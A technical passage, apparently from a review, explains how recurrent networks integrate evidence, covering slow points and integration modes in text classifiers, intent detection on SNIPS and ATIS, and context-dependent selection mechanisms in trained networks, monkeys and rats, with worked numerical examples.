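Aitken and colleagues first used a synthetic language with $N + 1$ words, one for each class and one neutral. The correct label was the class whose word occurred most often, so the task was to count words. In the three-class version, two dimensions captured over 97% of the variance in the hidden states. The states filled a triangle, and the three readout vectors pointed about 120 degrees apart.

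The next experiments used real text from AG News, which contains news articles sorted into four topics, and DBPedia, which contains encyclopedia entries sorted into categories. The recurrent Jacobian at the slow points had two integration modes when there were three exclusive classes, and three modes when there were four.

Several modes with eigenvalues near 1 change how the linear analysis has to be read. The lasting effect of a word $x$ on the score of class $i$ is now a sum over the $m$ integration modes:

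$$\beta_i(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{m} (w_i \cdot r_a)\,(\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x).$$

If two modes have the same eigenvalue, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the individual vectors are arbitrary and only the plane they span is meaningful. In a topic classifier, a word about sport moves the state in some direction within the plane or space spanned by all the integration modes, so no single mode is a "sports mode".

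### Stars and emotions

The networks trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews with ratings from one to five stars had only two integration modes, whereas five exclusive classes would need four. Aitken and colleagues interpret them as sentiment and intensity. Sentiment separates one star from five, while intensity separates both extremes from the middle ratings.

A plausible reason for the second dimension is that training rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct choices. One number $z$ is enough to choose among ordered classes if the readout has suitable offsets. With scores $y_i = iz - i^2/2$ for $i$ from 1 to 5, the highest score always belongs to the rating nearest to $z$. At $z = 3.2$, for example, three stars scores 5.1, four stars 4.8 and two stars 4.4. But a single number for average sentiment can't distinguish a review that has contained nothing informative so far from one full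 of words like "okay", and the second is much better evidence for three stars.

Emotion labels, unlike topic labels, don't exclude one another. GoEmotions is a set of online comments that can each have several emotion labels, and a network trained on it makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label. Adding the same number to every score can therefore change the predictions. If a positive score means "yes", scores of (1, −1) mean that only the first emotion is present, but adding 2 to both gives (3, 1), which means that both are. The network can't drop the common part of the scores, so it needs $N$ totals for $N$ independent labels.

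Two independent labels have four possible answers (neither, the first, the second, both), and the states form a square with one answer at each corner. With three labels, they form a cube with eight corners. The real data fit this pattern less well than the synthetic data. In networks trained on three GoEmotions labels, the states stayed largely in two dimensions. Emotions that tend to occur together, or to exclude each other, leave some corners of the cube almost empty.

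### Predicting the dimension from word counts

The paper's most useful claim is that the number of dimensions can be estimated before looking inside the network. Aitken and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in each class, arranged the counts in a matrix, and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly each of a set of independent patterns contributes to the matrix. A few large singular values mean that a few patterns describe how all the words vary across the classes.

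The invented counts below show how five star ratings can lead to two dimensions.

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| bland | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| decent | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| perfect | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Subtracting each word's average across the ratings removes the common part, just as with the scores. "Awful" becomes (6, 1, −2, −3, −2). Every row is now a combination of two patterns, a sentiment pattern $s = (-2, -1, 0, 1, 2)$ and an intensity pattern $e = (2, -1, -2, -1, 2)$. "Awful" is $-2s + e$, "bland" is $-2s - e$, "decent" is $2s - e$ and "perfect" is $2s + e$. The singular values are 12.6 for sentiment and 7.5 for intensity, and the other two are zero. If there were four topics and each word occurred in only one of them, the matrix would have three equal singular values and the predicted shape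 would be a tetrahedron.

The formula for $\beta_i(x)$ explains why this should work. It makes the table of lasting scores, for all words and all classes, the product of a matrix with $m$ columns and a matrix with $m$ rows, so the table's rank is at most $m$. A network with two integration modes can therefore apply only word scores built from two patterns. The largest singular values and their patterns give the best approximation of the table at any chosen rank, so they indicate how much a network would lose by keeping fewer totals.

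However, the counts only approximate the scores. A classifier that treats words as independent evidence should add up the logarithms of their frequencies, which are roughly proportional to the counts only when a word's frequency varies little between classes. Counts also ignore word order, and shuffling the words in a document reduced the networks' accuracy somewhat. Real data rarely give singular values of exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff below which to ignore them.

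### When a network keeps fewer totals

The same data can produce different shapes. On the four topics of AG News, the UGRNN always learned a square, which needs two totals instead of three. L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights during training, also reduced the number of dimensions. As the penalty grew, a two-dimensional memory shrank to a line and then to a point, and a tetrahedron flattened into a square. This may be because each integration mode needs weights strong enough to sustain it, so a mode survives training only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

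A square can separate four classes because the readout only has to find the nearest corner, but it can fail when a document mixes evidence for opposite corners. Suppose words of classes A, B, C and D move the state by (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each class's score is the dot product of the state with the same vector. A document with four A words, two B words, three C words and no D words should count as A. On the square, the C words cancel three of the A words and the state ends at (1, 2), so B scores 2 and A scores only 1. A tetrahedron would give the right answer. If articles rarely mix evidence for opposite corners, the square loses little accuracy.

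So $N - 1$ totals are enough to preserve every difference between the scores, and a network that only counts needs at most that many. The type of network and the training penalty affect the geometry as well as the dataset, so the claim that the dataset determines it is too strong. A square can result from either two independent labels or four exclusive classes, so the shape doesn't identify the task either.

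### What the linear analysis adds

Principal component analysis alone cannot distinguish a network that keeps running totals from one that quickly forgets earlier words. It would find two dimensions even in a three-class network whose memory halved at every step, because words of the three classes would still push the state in three directions on a plane. Such a network would decide mostly on the last few words. Linearisation can distinguish the two because the eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian show how quickly the memory fades.

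The number of integration modes is therefore the stronger evidence for the simplex. It is also harder to get by accident than the single mode in the sentiment networks, because every ghost has one such mode, but the search for slow points does not itself produce a second or third. Aitken and colleagues leave open whether their surfaces consist of exact fixed points or only slow ones.

A three-class network that classified long documents accurately with only one integration mode would count against the theory, unless the word counts also had only one large singular value. Integration modes that the informative words don't affect would also count against it. A direct test would be to remove one of the two modes from a three-class network and check whether the network then confuses the classes that the remaining mode can't separate.

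### Short queries with seven possible intents

The clearest challenge to the $N - 1$ rule comes from intent detection, the task of recognising what a user is asking for. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, studied SNIPS, which has 14,484 queries divided almost evenly among seven intents. Their January 2026 paper extends the analysis to ATIS, a set of flight enquiries in which one intent dominates.

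The rule predicts six dimensions for SNIPS. In the 2026 paper, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs with ten random seeds for each combination of layer sizes, and counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance. With an embedding layer of 10 units and a hidden layer of 20, the count was four for the vanilla network and the GRU, and five for the LSTM. The count changed with the layer sizes, and for every embedding size in the 2024 tests, at least one hidden-layer size gave fewer than six dimensions without reducing accuracy.

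This is a problem for $N - 1$ as a fixed rule but not necessarily for the prediction from word counts, which these papers don't test. Requests to play music and to add a song to a playlist share vocabulary, so the seven intents may well have fewer than six large singular values. The 95% threshold can also exclude small dimensions that matter, such as the brief displacement that handles "not" in the sentiment networks.

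More surprisingly, the search for fixed points found a few separate stable points and saddles instead of a continuous surface. The search was run with the input set to zero and started from more than 25,000 states.

| Network (embedding and hidden size) | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (10) | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla (16) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
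| GRU (10) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU (16) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The 2024 paper reports the same counts, so the later one adds no new evidence about them. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues treated the number of intents as an upper limit on the number of stable points, but four networks are weak evidence for a general limit. In the 10-unit GRU, a saddle separated each pair of stable points, as expected if the network settles into one of a few final states.

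The 16-unit GRU has only three stable points, but the final states of its test queries form seven well-separated clusters, each closely aligned with the readout vector of its intent. At least four intents therefore have no stable point of their own. The network classifies each query after the last word, before the state has had time to settle.

The queries are short enough for this to work. Over the five words of "Play twenties on Groove Shark", for example, even a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 keeps 66% of the first word's effect until the end. The cutoff of $q < 10^{-8}$ is also very strict for such short queries. The clusters lie about 4 to 6 units from the starting state, so a drift of 0.1 over ten words would hardly matter. That drift allows $q$ to be as high as $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 5,000 times the cutoff. A sheet of states could therefore be slow enough for the task, and the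 optimiser could still slide off it to the few points where motion stops. Measuring time constants along the paths of real queries would help settle whether these networks lack a slow surface or the search was too strict to find one.

### What happens to rare intents

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained a GRU with 64 hidden units on ATIS and analysed the 16 intents that occur in both the training and the test data. Nine principal components captured 95% of the variance, fewer than the 15 expected from $N - 1$. The network's accuracy was 93.7%, but requests about flights make up 73.7% of the data, and always answering "flight" would score 71% on these test queries.

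The common intents formed separate clusters, while most of the rare ones overlapped in one dense region. The paper measures separation and alignment for each intent to distinguish two kinds of failure. Separation is the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when queries are much closer to others with the same intent than to the nearest other group. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between an intent's readout vector and the centre of its group. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the network's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

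| Intent | Training queries | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Airport | 20 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Distance | 20 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| Flight number | 12 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

"Meal" and "distance" fail on both measures. The queries about flight numbers form a group, but the readout vector points well away from it. The "aircraft" and "airport" queries form poorly separated groups, but their readout vectors point in the right direction, and the network still classifies many of these queries correctly. Rarity alone doesn't explain the failures, since "airport" and "distance" each had 20 training queries.

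Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2025), in *Bias in Intent Detection*, had already proposed clustering and readout alignment, along with trajectory sparsity, as measures of bias. The ATIS results support this use only tentatively. The test set contains six queries about meals and eight about flight numbers, so a couple of different answers would change the scores for these intents a lot. Alignment also ignores the length of the readout vectors and the offsets, both of which can favour a common class. "Quantity" has good separation (0.77) and alignment (0.88) but an F1 of only 0.55, because the network also gave that label to queries with other intents.

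The ATIS analysis uses principal components, distances and angles, but not fixed points or Jacobians. It locates the final states of the rare intents but doesn't show how the network reached them. The network may never have moved the state far enough in response to the rare words, or it may have moved it correctly and then lost the evidence before the query ended. The input Jacobian and the left eigenvectors of the slow modes could distinguish these cases.

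## Two noisy signals and a cue: how a network integrates one and ignores the other

A cue can change the effect of a whole stream of evidence for as long as a trial lasts, much as the word "not" changes the effect of the next few words. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied such a task, first in monkeys and then in a trained recurrent network. Two noisy signals arrive together, and a cue determines which one the correct answer depends on.

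The monkeys watched a cloud of dots for 750 milliseconds. The dots tended to move left or right and to be red or green, and the strengths of these two tendencies varied independently from trial to trial. The monkey fixed its gaze on a mark whose shape and colour indicated whether to judge motion or colour, and it answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers under the two cues.

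### The irrelevant signal reaches the accumulator

Mante and colleagues recorded 1,402 single cells and small groups of cells in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They found the irrelevant signal there at nearly full strength, which counts against the obvious explanation that the brain filters it out before it reaches the area that accumulates evidence. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore shifted the population's activity more than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choices.

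The geometry looked stable too. Activity moved along one direction as a choice developed, and this "choice axis" was about the same under both cues, as were the directions that encoded motion and colour. So Mante and colleagues also rejected the idea that the cue turns the relevant input towards the choice axis, or the choice axis towards the relevant input. (The evidence was less clear for colour in the second monkey, where the colour signal resembled the choice signal and a filter remained possible.)

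### One network with two selection vectors

They then trained a recurrent network on a version of the task to see what mechanism it would learn. At every step, the network received one noisy number for motion and one for colour. Two other inputs, each 0 or 1, gave the context cue and stayed constant through the trial. The network was trained to output +1 or −1 at the end, depending on the relevant signal. The cue did not change the strength of either signal, so the network had to do any selection internally.

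With both signals set to zero and the cue held constant, the search for slow points found a row of them with a stable point at each end, one for each answer. Changing the cue replaced this row with another in a different part of the state space, running in nearly the same direction. Mante and colleagues interpreted each row as an approximate line attractor, but a 2025 reanalysis disputes this. Networks trained differently can solve the task without a line attractor. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2021) reports line attractors in networks whose cue disappears before the dots arrive, so the networks must also remember the context.

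To find out how the network selects an input, Mante and colleagues started it at a slow point and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse initially pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state settled, it moved further along the line when motion was relevant, but back towards its starting point when colour was relevant. The linear equations at the slow points reproduced these paths well.

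Both signals entered the hidden state, but the network integrated only the relevant one because the selection vector changed with the cue and stayed at right angles to the irrelevant signal's effect all along the line.

The cue is an additive input, but it moves the network's state to a region where the squashing function has different slopes $D$, and this changes the recurrent Jacobian.

The two-unit example from the introduction needs only one change to do the same. Call its Jacobian $J_1$, and suppose that a second cue removes the connection from the second unit to the first:

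$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

(In a larger network, the cue could do this by saturating units that relay activity from one group to another.) The line of fixed points is still the horizontal axis, but the selection vector changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. Let signal A have the immediate effect $(0, 1)$ and signal B the effect $(1, -1)$ under both cues. The table shows the state's position along the line after one pulse.

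| Steps later | A, cue 1 | B, cue 1 | A, cue 2 | B, cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network retains A and loses B under cue 1, and does the opposite under cue 2. The line and the inputs are the same under both cues. The top row is also identical, so the cue has no visible effect at the moment a pulse arrives.

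A network can select a signal this way without being a good accumulator. Mante and colleagues trained another network on strong, noise-free signals, so a brief sample was enough to choose an answer. It developed a saddle point instead of a line, and its state quickly moved to one side or the other. A third network had to drift towards one answer as time ran out, and its slow points formed a curve leading to a single stable point. In both networks, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode still determined which signal had an effect.

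In the monkey recordings, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, while in the network they lasted as long as the input. The recordings are also consistent with other mechanisms, which is a larger problem than this mismatch.

### Splitting the effect of context into parts

Pagan and colleagues, a team that included Mante and Sussillo, returned to the question with a piece of algebra. Write $i$ for the immediate effect of one pulse of a given signal on the hidden state, and $s$ for the selection vector. The network remembers $s \cdot i$. Both vectors may depend on the context, so give them the subscript R when the signal is relevant and I when it is irrelevant. To solve the task, a network must make $s_R \cdot i_R$ larger than $s_I \cdot i_I$. With $\Delta$ for the difference between contexts (relevant minus irrelevant) and a bar for the average of the two, the identity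 is

$$s_R \cdot i_R - s_I \cdot i_I = \Delta s \cdot \bar{i} + \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i.$$

Multiplying out each term on the right confirms it:

$$\Delta s \cdot \bar{i} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_R \cdot i_R + s_R \cdot i_I - s_I \cdot i_R - s_I \cdot i_I\right),$$

$$\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_R \cdot i_R - s_R \cdot i_I + s_I \cdot i_R - s_I \cdot i_I\right).$$

The mixed products cancel when the two lines are added, and the left-hand side remains.

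Pagan and colleagues then split $\Delta i$ into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. This requires the line to have the same direction in both contexts. (If the line turns, their extended version has four components.) Let $\rho$ be a vector of length 1 along the line. Scaling the selection vector so that $s \cdot \rho = 1$ in each context makes the part along the line especially simple:

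$$\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i = \rho \cdot \Delta i + \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i_{\perp}.$$

The first term on the right is the change in how far the pulse moves the state along the line when it arrives. The same scaling gives $\Delta s \cdot \rho = 0$, so changing the selection vector alters only what happens to activity off the line.

A network can therefore favour the relevant signal in three ways, and the two-unit example can use any of them. Each row of the table starts with $J_1$ and a signal whose effect is $(1, -1)$, which the network does not retain, and makes one change. With that change, the network retains a displacement of 1. The last column shows how much further along the line the state is than it would be without the change, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps after the pulse.

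| Mechanism | Selection vector | Input effect | Extra distance along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| Indirect input modulation (off the line) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| Direct input modulation (along the line) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

With direct input modulation, the context has an effect as soon as the pulse arrives. With the other two mechanisms, the effect starts at zero and grows as the state settles. Here those two produce identical values at every step, so measuring the position along the line can't distinguish them, however precise the measurement.

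Comparing the size of a signal between contexts can also mislead. Under indirect input modulation, the relevant effect $(1, 0)$ is shorter than the irrelevant effect $(1, -1)$. An analyst who compared these sizes to find a filter would conclude that the network suppresses the signal it integrates. Pagan and colleagues make the same objection to studies that treat a weaker representation of the irrelevant signal as evidence of early filtering.

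Each network is plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for the three pure mechanisms. The identity is exact, but the percentages need careful interpretation. Suppose the vertical components of both $s$ and $i$ go from 0 to 1 when a signal becomes relevant, while the horizontal component of $i$ stays at 0. The identity attributes half the effect to each change, although neither change would have any effect without the other. A mechanism's contribution can also be negative. If the selection vector stays at $(1, 1)$ and the input effect changes from $(1, -1)$ to $(0, 1)$, direct modulation contributes −1 and indirect modulation +2, which puts the network outside the triangle.

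### Training finds one corner of the triangle

The 2013 analysis by Mante and colleagues could have found only selection vector modulation, because its variables were the sums that enter the squashing function. As with the modifier words in sentiment networks, a context-dependent input effect can appear only if the variables are the function's outputs (the firing rates).

The two versions agree on how much the network remembers. Let $v$ be the fixed input weights of a signal, $s_x$ the selection vector for the sums and $s_r$ the one for the firing rates. The recurrent Jacobian in discrete time is $WD$ for the sums and $DW$ for the rates. If $s_r^\top DW = s_r^\top$, then multiplying both sides by $D$ gives $(s_r^\top D)WD = s_r^\top D$, so $s_x = D s_r$. Therefore

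$$s_x \cdot v = s_r \cdot (D v).$$

The slopes are part of the selection vector on the left and part of the input effect on the right, so the choice of variables partly determines which mechanism a network appears to use. Firing rates are the natural choice for comparison with neural recordings because electrodes measure them.

Using firing rates as the variables, Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 units from different random starting weights. The networks clustered near the selection-vector corner, so the 2013 conclusion still describes what training usually produces. But the trained networks covered only a small part of the triangle, and the algebra could be used to build networks in the rest of it.

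They started from a trained network and recalculated a signal's input weights. These weights don't affect the slow points, because the search for slow points sets the signals to zero. Each of the three components is a linear function of the input weights, so linear algebra is enough to find weights that set any two components to zero, make the third large, and leave the network with no memory of the signal in the context where it is irrelevant. The same recurrent connections, with the same pair of selection vectors, can therefore support any of the mechanisms, depending on where the signal enters.

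Networks from every part of the triangle performed the task well. When Pagan and colleagues averaged the networks' activity over trials and plotted it as Mante and colleagues had, the plots all qualitatively resembled those from the animals' recordings. The irrelevant signal was visible even in networks that relied on input modulation, because input modulation can shrink the signal's effect along the selection vector while leaving it large in other directions. The 2013 recordings are still hard to reconcile with the irrelevant signal being blocked completely, but they don't rule out input modulation.

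### Rats that solve the task differently

Averaging hides the difference in timing between direct input modulation and the other two mechanisms. To measure it, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task that used separate clicks. Each trial contained 1.3 seconds of clicks, at 40 per second on average. Every click came from the left or the right and had a high or a low pitch. In one context the rat had to turn towards the side with more clicks, and in the other it had to turn right if most clicks were high and left if most were low.

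Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons from seven rats. Because the timing of every click was random and known, they could use regression to estimate how an average click moved the neural activity along the choice axis. The choice axes in the two contexts differed by only 1.6 degrees on average, so the three-part split applies. They summarised each rat's extra response to relevant clicks by its slope over time. A flat response suggests direct input modulation, and a rising one suggests either of the other two components. The slopes varied widely between rats, and a rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for pitch.

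The theory also predicts that, with selection vector modulation or indirect input modulation, context makes little difference to how the last clicks affect behaviour and more difference to how early ones do, because the network has no time to settle after a click that arrives just before the decision. With direct input modulation, context should matter equally for all clicks. In the two-unit example, a click three steps before the decision gains 0.875 from being relevant, and one at the moment of decision gains nothing.

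So a rat whose neural response rises steeply should show a steep decline in the effect of context on late clicks. To keep the two measurements separate, Pagan and colleagues took the neural slope from clicks in the first half of the trial and the behavioural slope from clicks in the second half. The correlation between the two slopes was −0.73, in the predicted direction.

This is good evidence that the timing differences are real, because noise in the recordings wouldn't line up with behaviour measured on different clicks. But the sample is small, with 14 points from seven animals. One rat supplied 2,047 of the neurons, and three supplied fewer than 100 each. Within location or pitch alone, the correlation was −0.71, but the significance level was only $P < 0.1$.

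Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't generally separate selection vector modulation from input modulation. The distinction matters for anatomy because a changed selection vector means that the cue acts on the circuit that makes the decision, while a changed input could originate in a sensory area. But the input can also change without any change upstream, as in their artificial networks, where the signal arrives unchanged in both contexts and the slopes of the units that receive it produce the modulation.

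### What the connections allow

Knowing how a network is wired can rule out some mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues studied networks whose recurrent weight matrix has low rank, meaning that it is a sum of a few simple pieces. In the simplest case, rank one, the matrix is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{N}\, m\, n^\top,$$

where $N$ is the number of units. The network reads its own activity along the vector $n$ and writes the result back along $m$.

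With firing rates as the variables, the recurrent Jacobian is $DW = \tfrac{1}{N}(Dm)\,n^\top$. Multiplying this matrix on the left by any row vector gives a multiple of $n^\top$, so its left eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, the selection vector, must point along $n$. The cue changes $D$ but not $n$, so it can't rotate the selection vector of a rank-one network. The network can still solve the task because the effect of a signal is $Dv$, and the cue can change how much of it lies along $n$. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 such networks and found, as the algebra implies, that the selection vectors kept their direction while the directions of the input effects changed.

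To get a selection vector that turns, the signal needs somewhere to wait. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network with an intermediate variable for each signal. A signal enters its intermediate variable in the same way under both cues, and the cue then determines whether it can pass from there to the decision variable. With $E$ for the strength of each link, the total effect of a signal on the decision is

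$$E_{\text{input}\to\text{decision}} + E_{\text{input}\to\text{intermediate}}\; E_{\text{intermediate}\to\text{decision}}.$$

Changing either link from the input counts as input modulation. Changing the link from the intermediate variable to the decision counts as selection vector modulation. In the two-unit example, the second unit is the intermediate variable, and the 0.5 in the top row of $J_1$ is its link to the decision.

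Zhang and colleagues also derive the selection vector directly from the connections. It is the vector that reads activity into the decision variable, plus a weighted copy of the vector that reads activity into the intermediate variable. The weight is the strength of the link between the two variables, so when the cue cuts the link, only the first vector remains. The derived vector agreed with the left eigenvector of the Jacobian in 1,000 networks. The derivation also explains the change in the selection vector in terms of particular connections, which the eigenvector alone does not.

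A rank-one network cannot use selection vector modulation, which Pagan and colleagues note requires a rank of at least two, but a network of higher rank may still rely on input modulation. The result for rank one also depends on the choice of variables. In the variables of the 2013 paper, the selection vector of a rank-one network is $Dn$, which changes with the cue, and the input effect is constant, so the same network would count as a pure case of selection vector modulation.

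The rank-one and rank-three networks use opposite mechanisms by construction, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell them apart when they plotted the networks' averaged activity the way the 2013 study did.

### Two models that fit the same monkeys

Those comparisons rely on plots looking alike, which leaves open whether a precise fit to the recordings could decide between the mechanisms. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, tried this with the 2013 monkey data. They didn't linearise a trained network. They fitted linear equations to the neural activity itself:

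$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad \text{activity}_t \approx C z_t.$$

Here $z$ is a hidden state with fewer than 20 dimensions, $u$ contains the motion and colour signals, and $C$ maps the state onto the recorded cells. The fit also estimates the signals, which may vary over time but are the same in both contexts. In one model, the recurrent matrix $A$ can differ between contexts while the input matrix $B$ stays fixed, and in the other the roles are reversed.

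The two models predicted held-out conditions about equally well. A model in which neither matrix could change did substantially worse, and letting both change brought no improvement. Some part of the linear equations must therefore depend on the context, but the fit doesn't determine which. A more flexible model that allowed nonlinear dynamics did hardly any better, so the ambiguity doesn't seem to come from the models being linear. All of them explained around 27% of the variance, which is less of a concern than it sounds because the data were unsmoothed and included cells that rarely fired.

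The table compares the two models for the monkey that the paper analyses in detail.

| | Recurrent matrix changes | Input matrix changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the hidden state | 16 | 18 |
| Largest eigenvalue magnitude | 0.96 (motion context), 0.99 (colour context) | 0.98 |
| Share of modes with magnitude above 0.8 | 35% (motion), 41% (colour) | 55% |
| Irrelevant input compared with relevant | the same | 38% weaker (motion), 22% weaker (colour) |
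| Activity after a brief push in a random direction | grows, then decays | decays from the start |

The required input changes are small. The inputs weakened, and their directions turned by about 33 degrees for motion and 25 degrees for colour. A modest turn can have a large effect if the input is already far from the selection vector. An input at 60 degrees to that vector projects half its length onto it, and turning the input another 30 degrees away reduces the projection to zero. Changes of this size were easy to miss in the 2013 plots, and Soldado-Magraner and colleagues show that the model with changing inputs reproduces those plots.

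Both models have several fairly slow modes, whereas a line attractor has one. Even these slow modes decay noticeably within a trial. The paper's time constants imply steps of 50 milliseconds, so a trial has 15 steps, and a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.8 keeps only 3.5% of its content to the end. The slowest mode in the model with changing inputs keeps 74%. Relevant evidence entered mainly through modes with eigenvalue magnitudes between 0.7 and 0.8 and appeared later in the trial along more persistent modes. When Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted the same models to simulated activity from a trained network, they found fewer slow modes and no sign of these two phases.

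The analysis used only correct trials, on which the choice always agrees with the relevant signal. Slow activity late in a trial could therefore reflect either accumulated evidence or a decision the monkey had already made. Most of the cells were recorded in separate sessions, so the fits describe average responses, not how the cells fluctuated together on a single trial.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

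Every network in the triangle can solve the task, so accuracy can't identify the mechanism. Averaged activity can't either, even when a model fits it closely. The response to single pulses narrows the possibilities, but along the choice axis it looks the same for selection vector modulation and indirect input modulation.

Setting the network's state directly, instead of driving it through the sensory input, would show whether the cue changes the selection vector or only the input. In the two-unit example, the analyst can set the state to $(0, 1)$ and let it settle. If the cue changes the selection vector, the state ends up at 1 under cue 1 and at 0 under cue 2. If the cue changes only the input, the recurrent Jacobian is the same in both contexts, so the state ends up at the same place in both. In an artificial network, the analyst can run this test with a few lines of code, or compute the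 left eigenvectors in both contexts and compare them.

In an animal, the push would have to produce the same change in firing rates under both cues. Injecting the same current isn't enough, because its effect on firing rates depends on the slopes $D$, which the cue may have altered. If it has, a rank-one network would appear to change its selection vector even though the vector stayed the same.

Pagan and colleagues propose recording many cells at once and fitting a model of their dynamics to estimate the selection vector in each context. Unlike the averaged data of 2013, such recordings show how activity on single trials fluctuates in directions that neither signal controls. Each fluctuation acts as a small, unplanned push. It is still unclear whether the fluctuations are large and varied enough to identify the selection vector.

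## What the line of slow points is when the nonlinear terms are kept

The selection vector is an eigenvector of a linear approximation, and that approximation is least reliable for the mode that stores the evidence. The small nonlinear terms it leaves out make little difference to a mode that decays quickly, but they determine what happens to the memory if the mode neither grows nor decays in the linear equations.

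### Three systems with the same linearisation

Compare three one-dimensional systems:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x^3, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = +x^3.$$

Each right-hand side has a derivative of 0 at $x = 0$, so all three equations have the same linearisation there. It predicts that a stored value never changes. The exact solution of the second equation is $x(t) = x_0/\sqrt{1 + 2x_0^2 t}$, and the third has the same solution with a minus sign in place of the plus sign. The table gives the stored value after 100 time units.

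| Stored value | $dx/dt = 0$ | $dx/dt = -x^3$ | $dx/dt = +x^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.058 | infinite after 50 units |
| 1 | 1 | 0.071 | infinite after 0.5 units |

The first system holds its stored value perfectly, the second leaks and the third diverges. The leak in the second has no fixed time constant because large values shrink proportionally faster than small ones. Stored values of 1 and 0.1 decay to 0.071 and 0.058, so a readout could still recover the sign of the evidence but hardly its amount.

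These examples show why the Hartman–Grobman theorem has to exclude perfect integrators. It covers only hyperbolic fixed points, where no eigenvalue has a real part of 0 (or, in discrete time, a magnitude of 1). Near such a point, it guarantees a continuous and reversible change of coordinates that turns the trajectories of the nonlinear system into those of the linear one. The first two systems have the same linearisation, so if the theorem held for both, such a change of coordinates would also turn one system into the other. That is impossible, because every point on the line stands still in one system and moves towards zero in the other.

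Adding a little linear decay makes the theorem apply, but it doesn't make the linear prediction accurate. Take

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.01x - x^3.$$

The time constant is 100 units, so the linear version predicts that a stored 1 falls to 0.37 after 100 units. With the cubic term included, it falls to 0.039. The linear and cubic terms are equal in size at $x = 0.1$, and beyond that the cubic term is larger. For a decay rate $\mu$, they are equal at $x = \sqrt{\mu}$, so the region where the eigenvalue gives the right speed narrows as the mode gets slower.

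A linear system also can't have exactly two stable points, one for each answer in a decision, because it has either a single fixed point or a whole line, plane or larger space of them. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (October 2025), Marraffa, Krause, Mante and Haller make this one of their main objections to the standard method. They also object that linear approximations are not valid around slow points. That is correct if "valid" means covered by the theorem, which needs a true fixed point. But Sussillo and Barak require only that the linear term be the largest over some range of states, and this may be enough for the length of a trial.

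### A curve in place of a straight line

Marraffa and colleagues keep the nonlinear terms but reduce the network to very few dimensions. In a linear system, a state that starts on the line through the fixed point along an eigenvector stays on that line. Nonlinear terms usually make the state drift off it, but there may be a curve, tangent to the line at the fixed point, such that a state that starts on the curve stays on it. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest curve or surface of this kind.

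A two-variable example has a slow variable $\eta$ and a fast variable $y$:

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = -0.3\,\eta, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + \eta^2.$$

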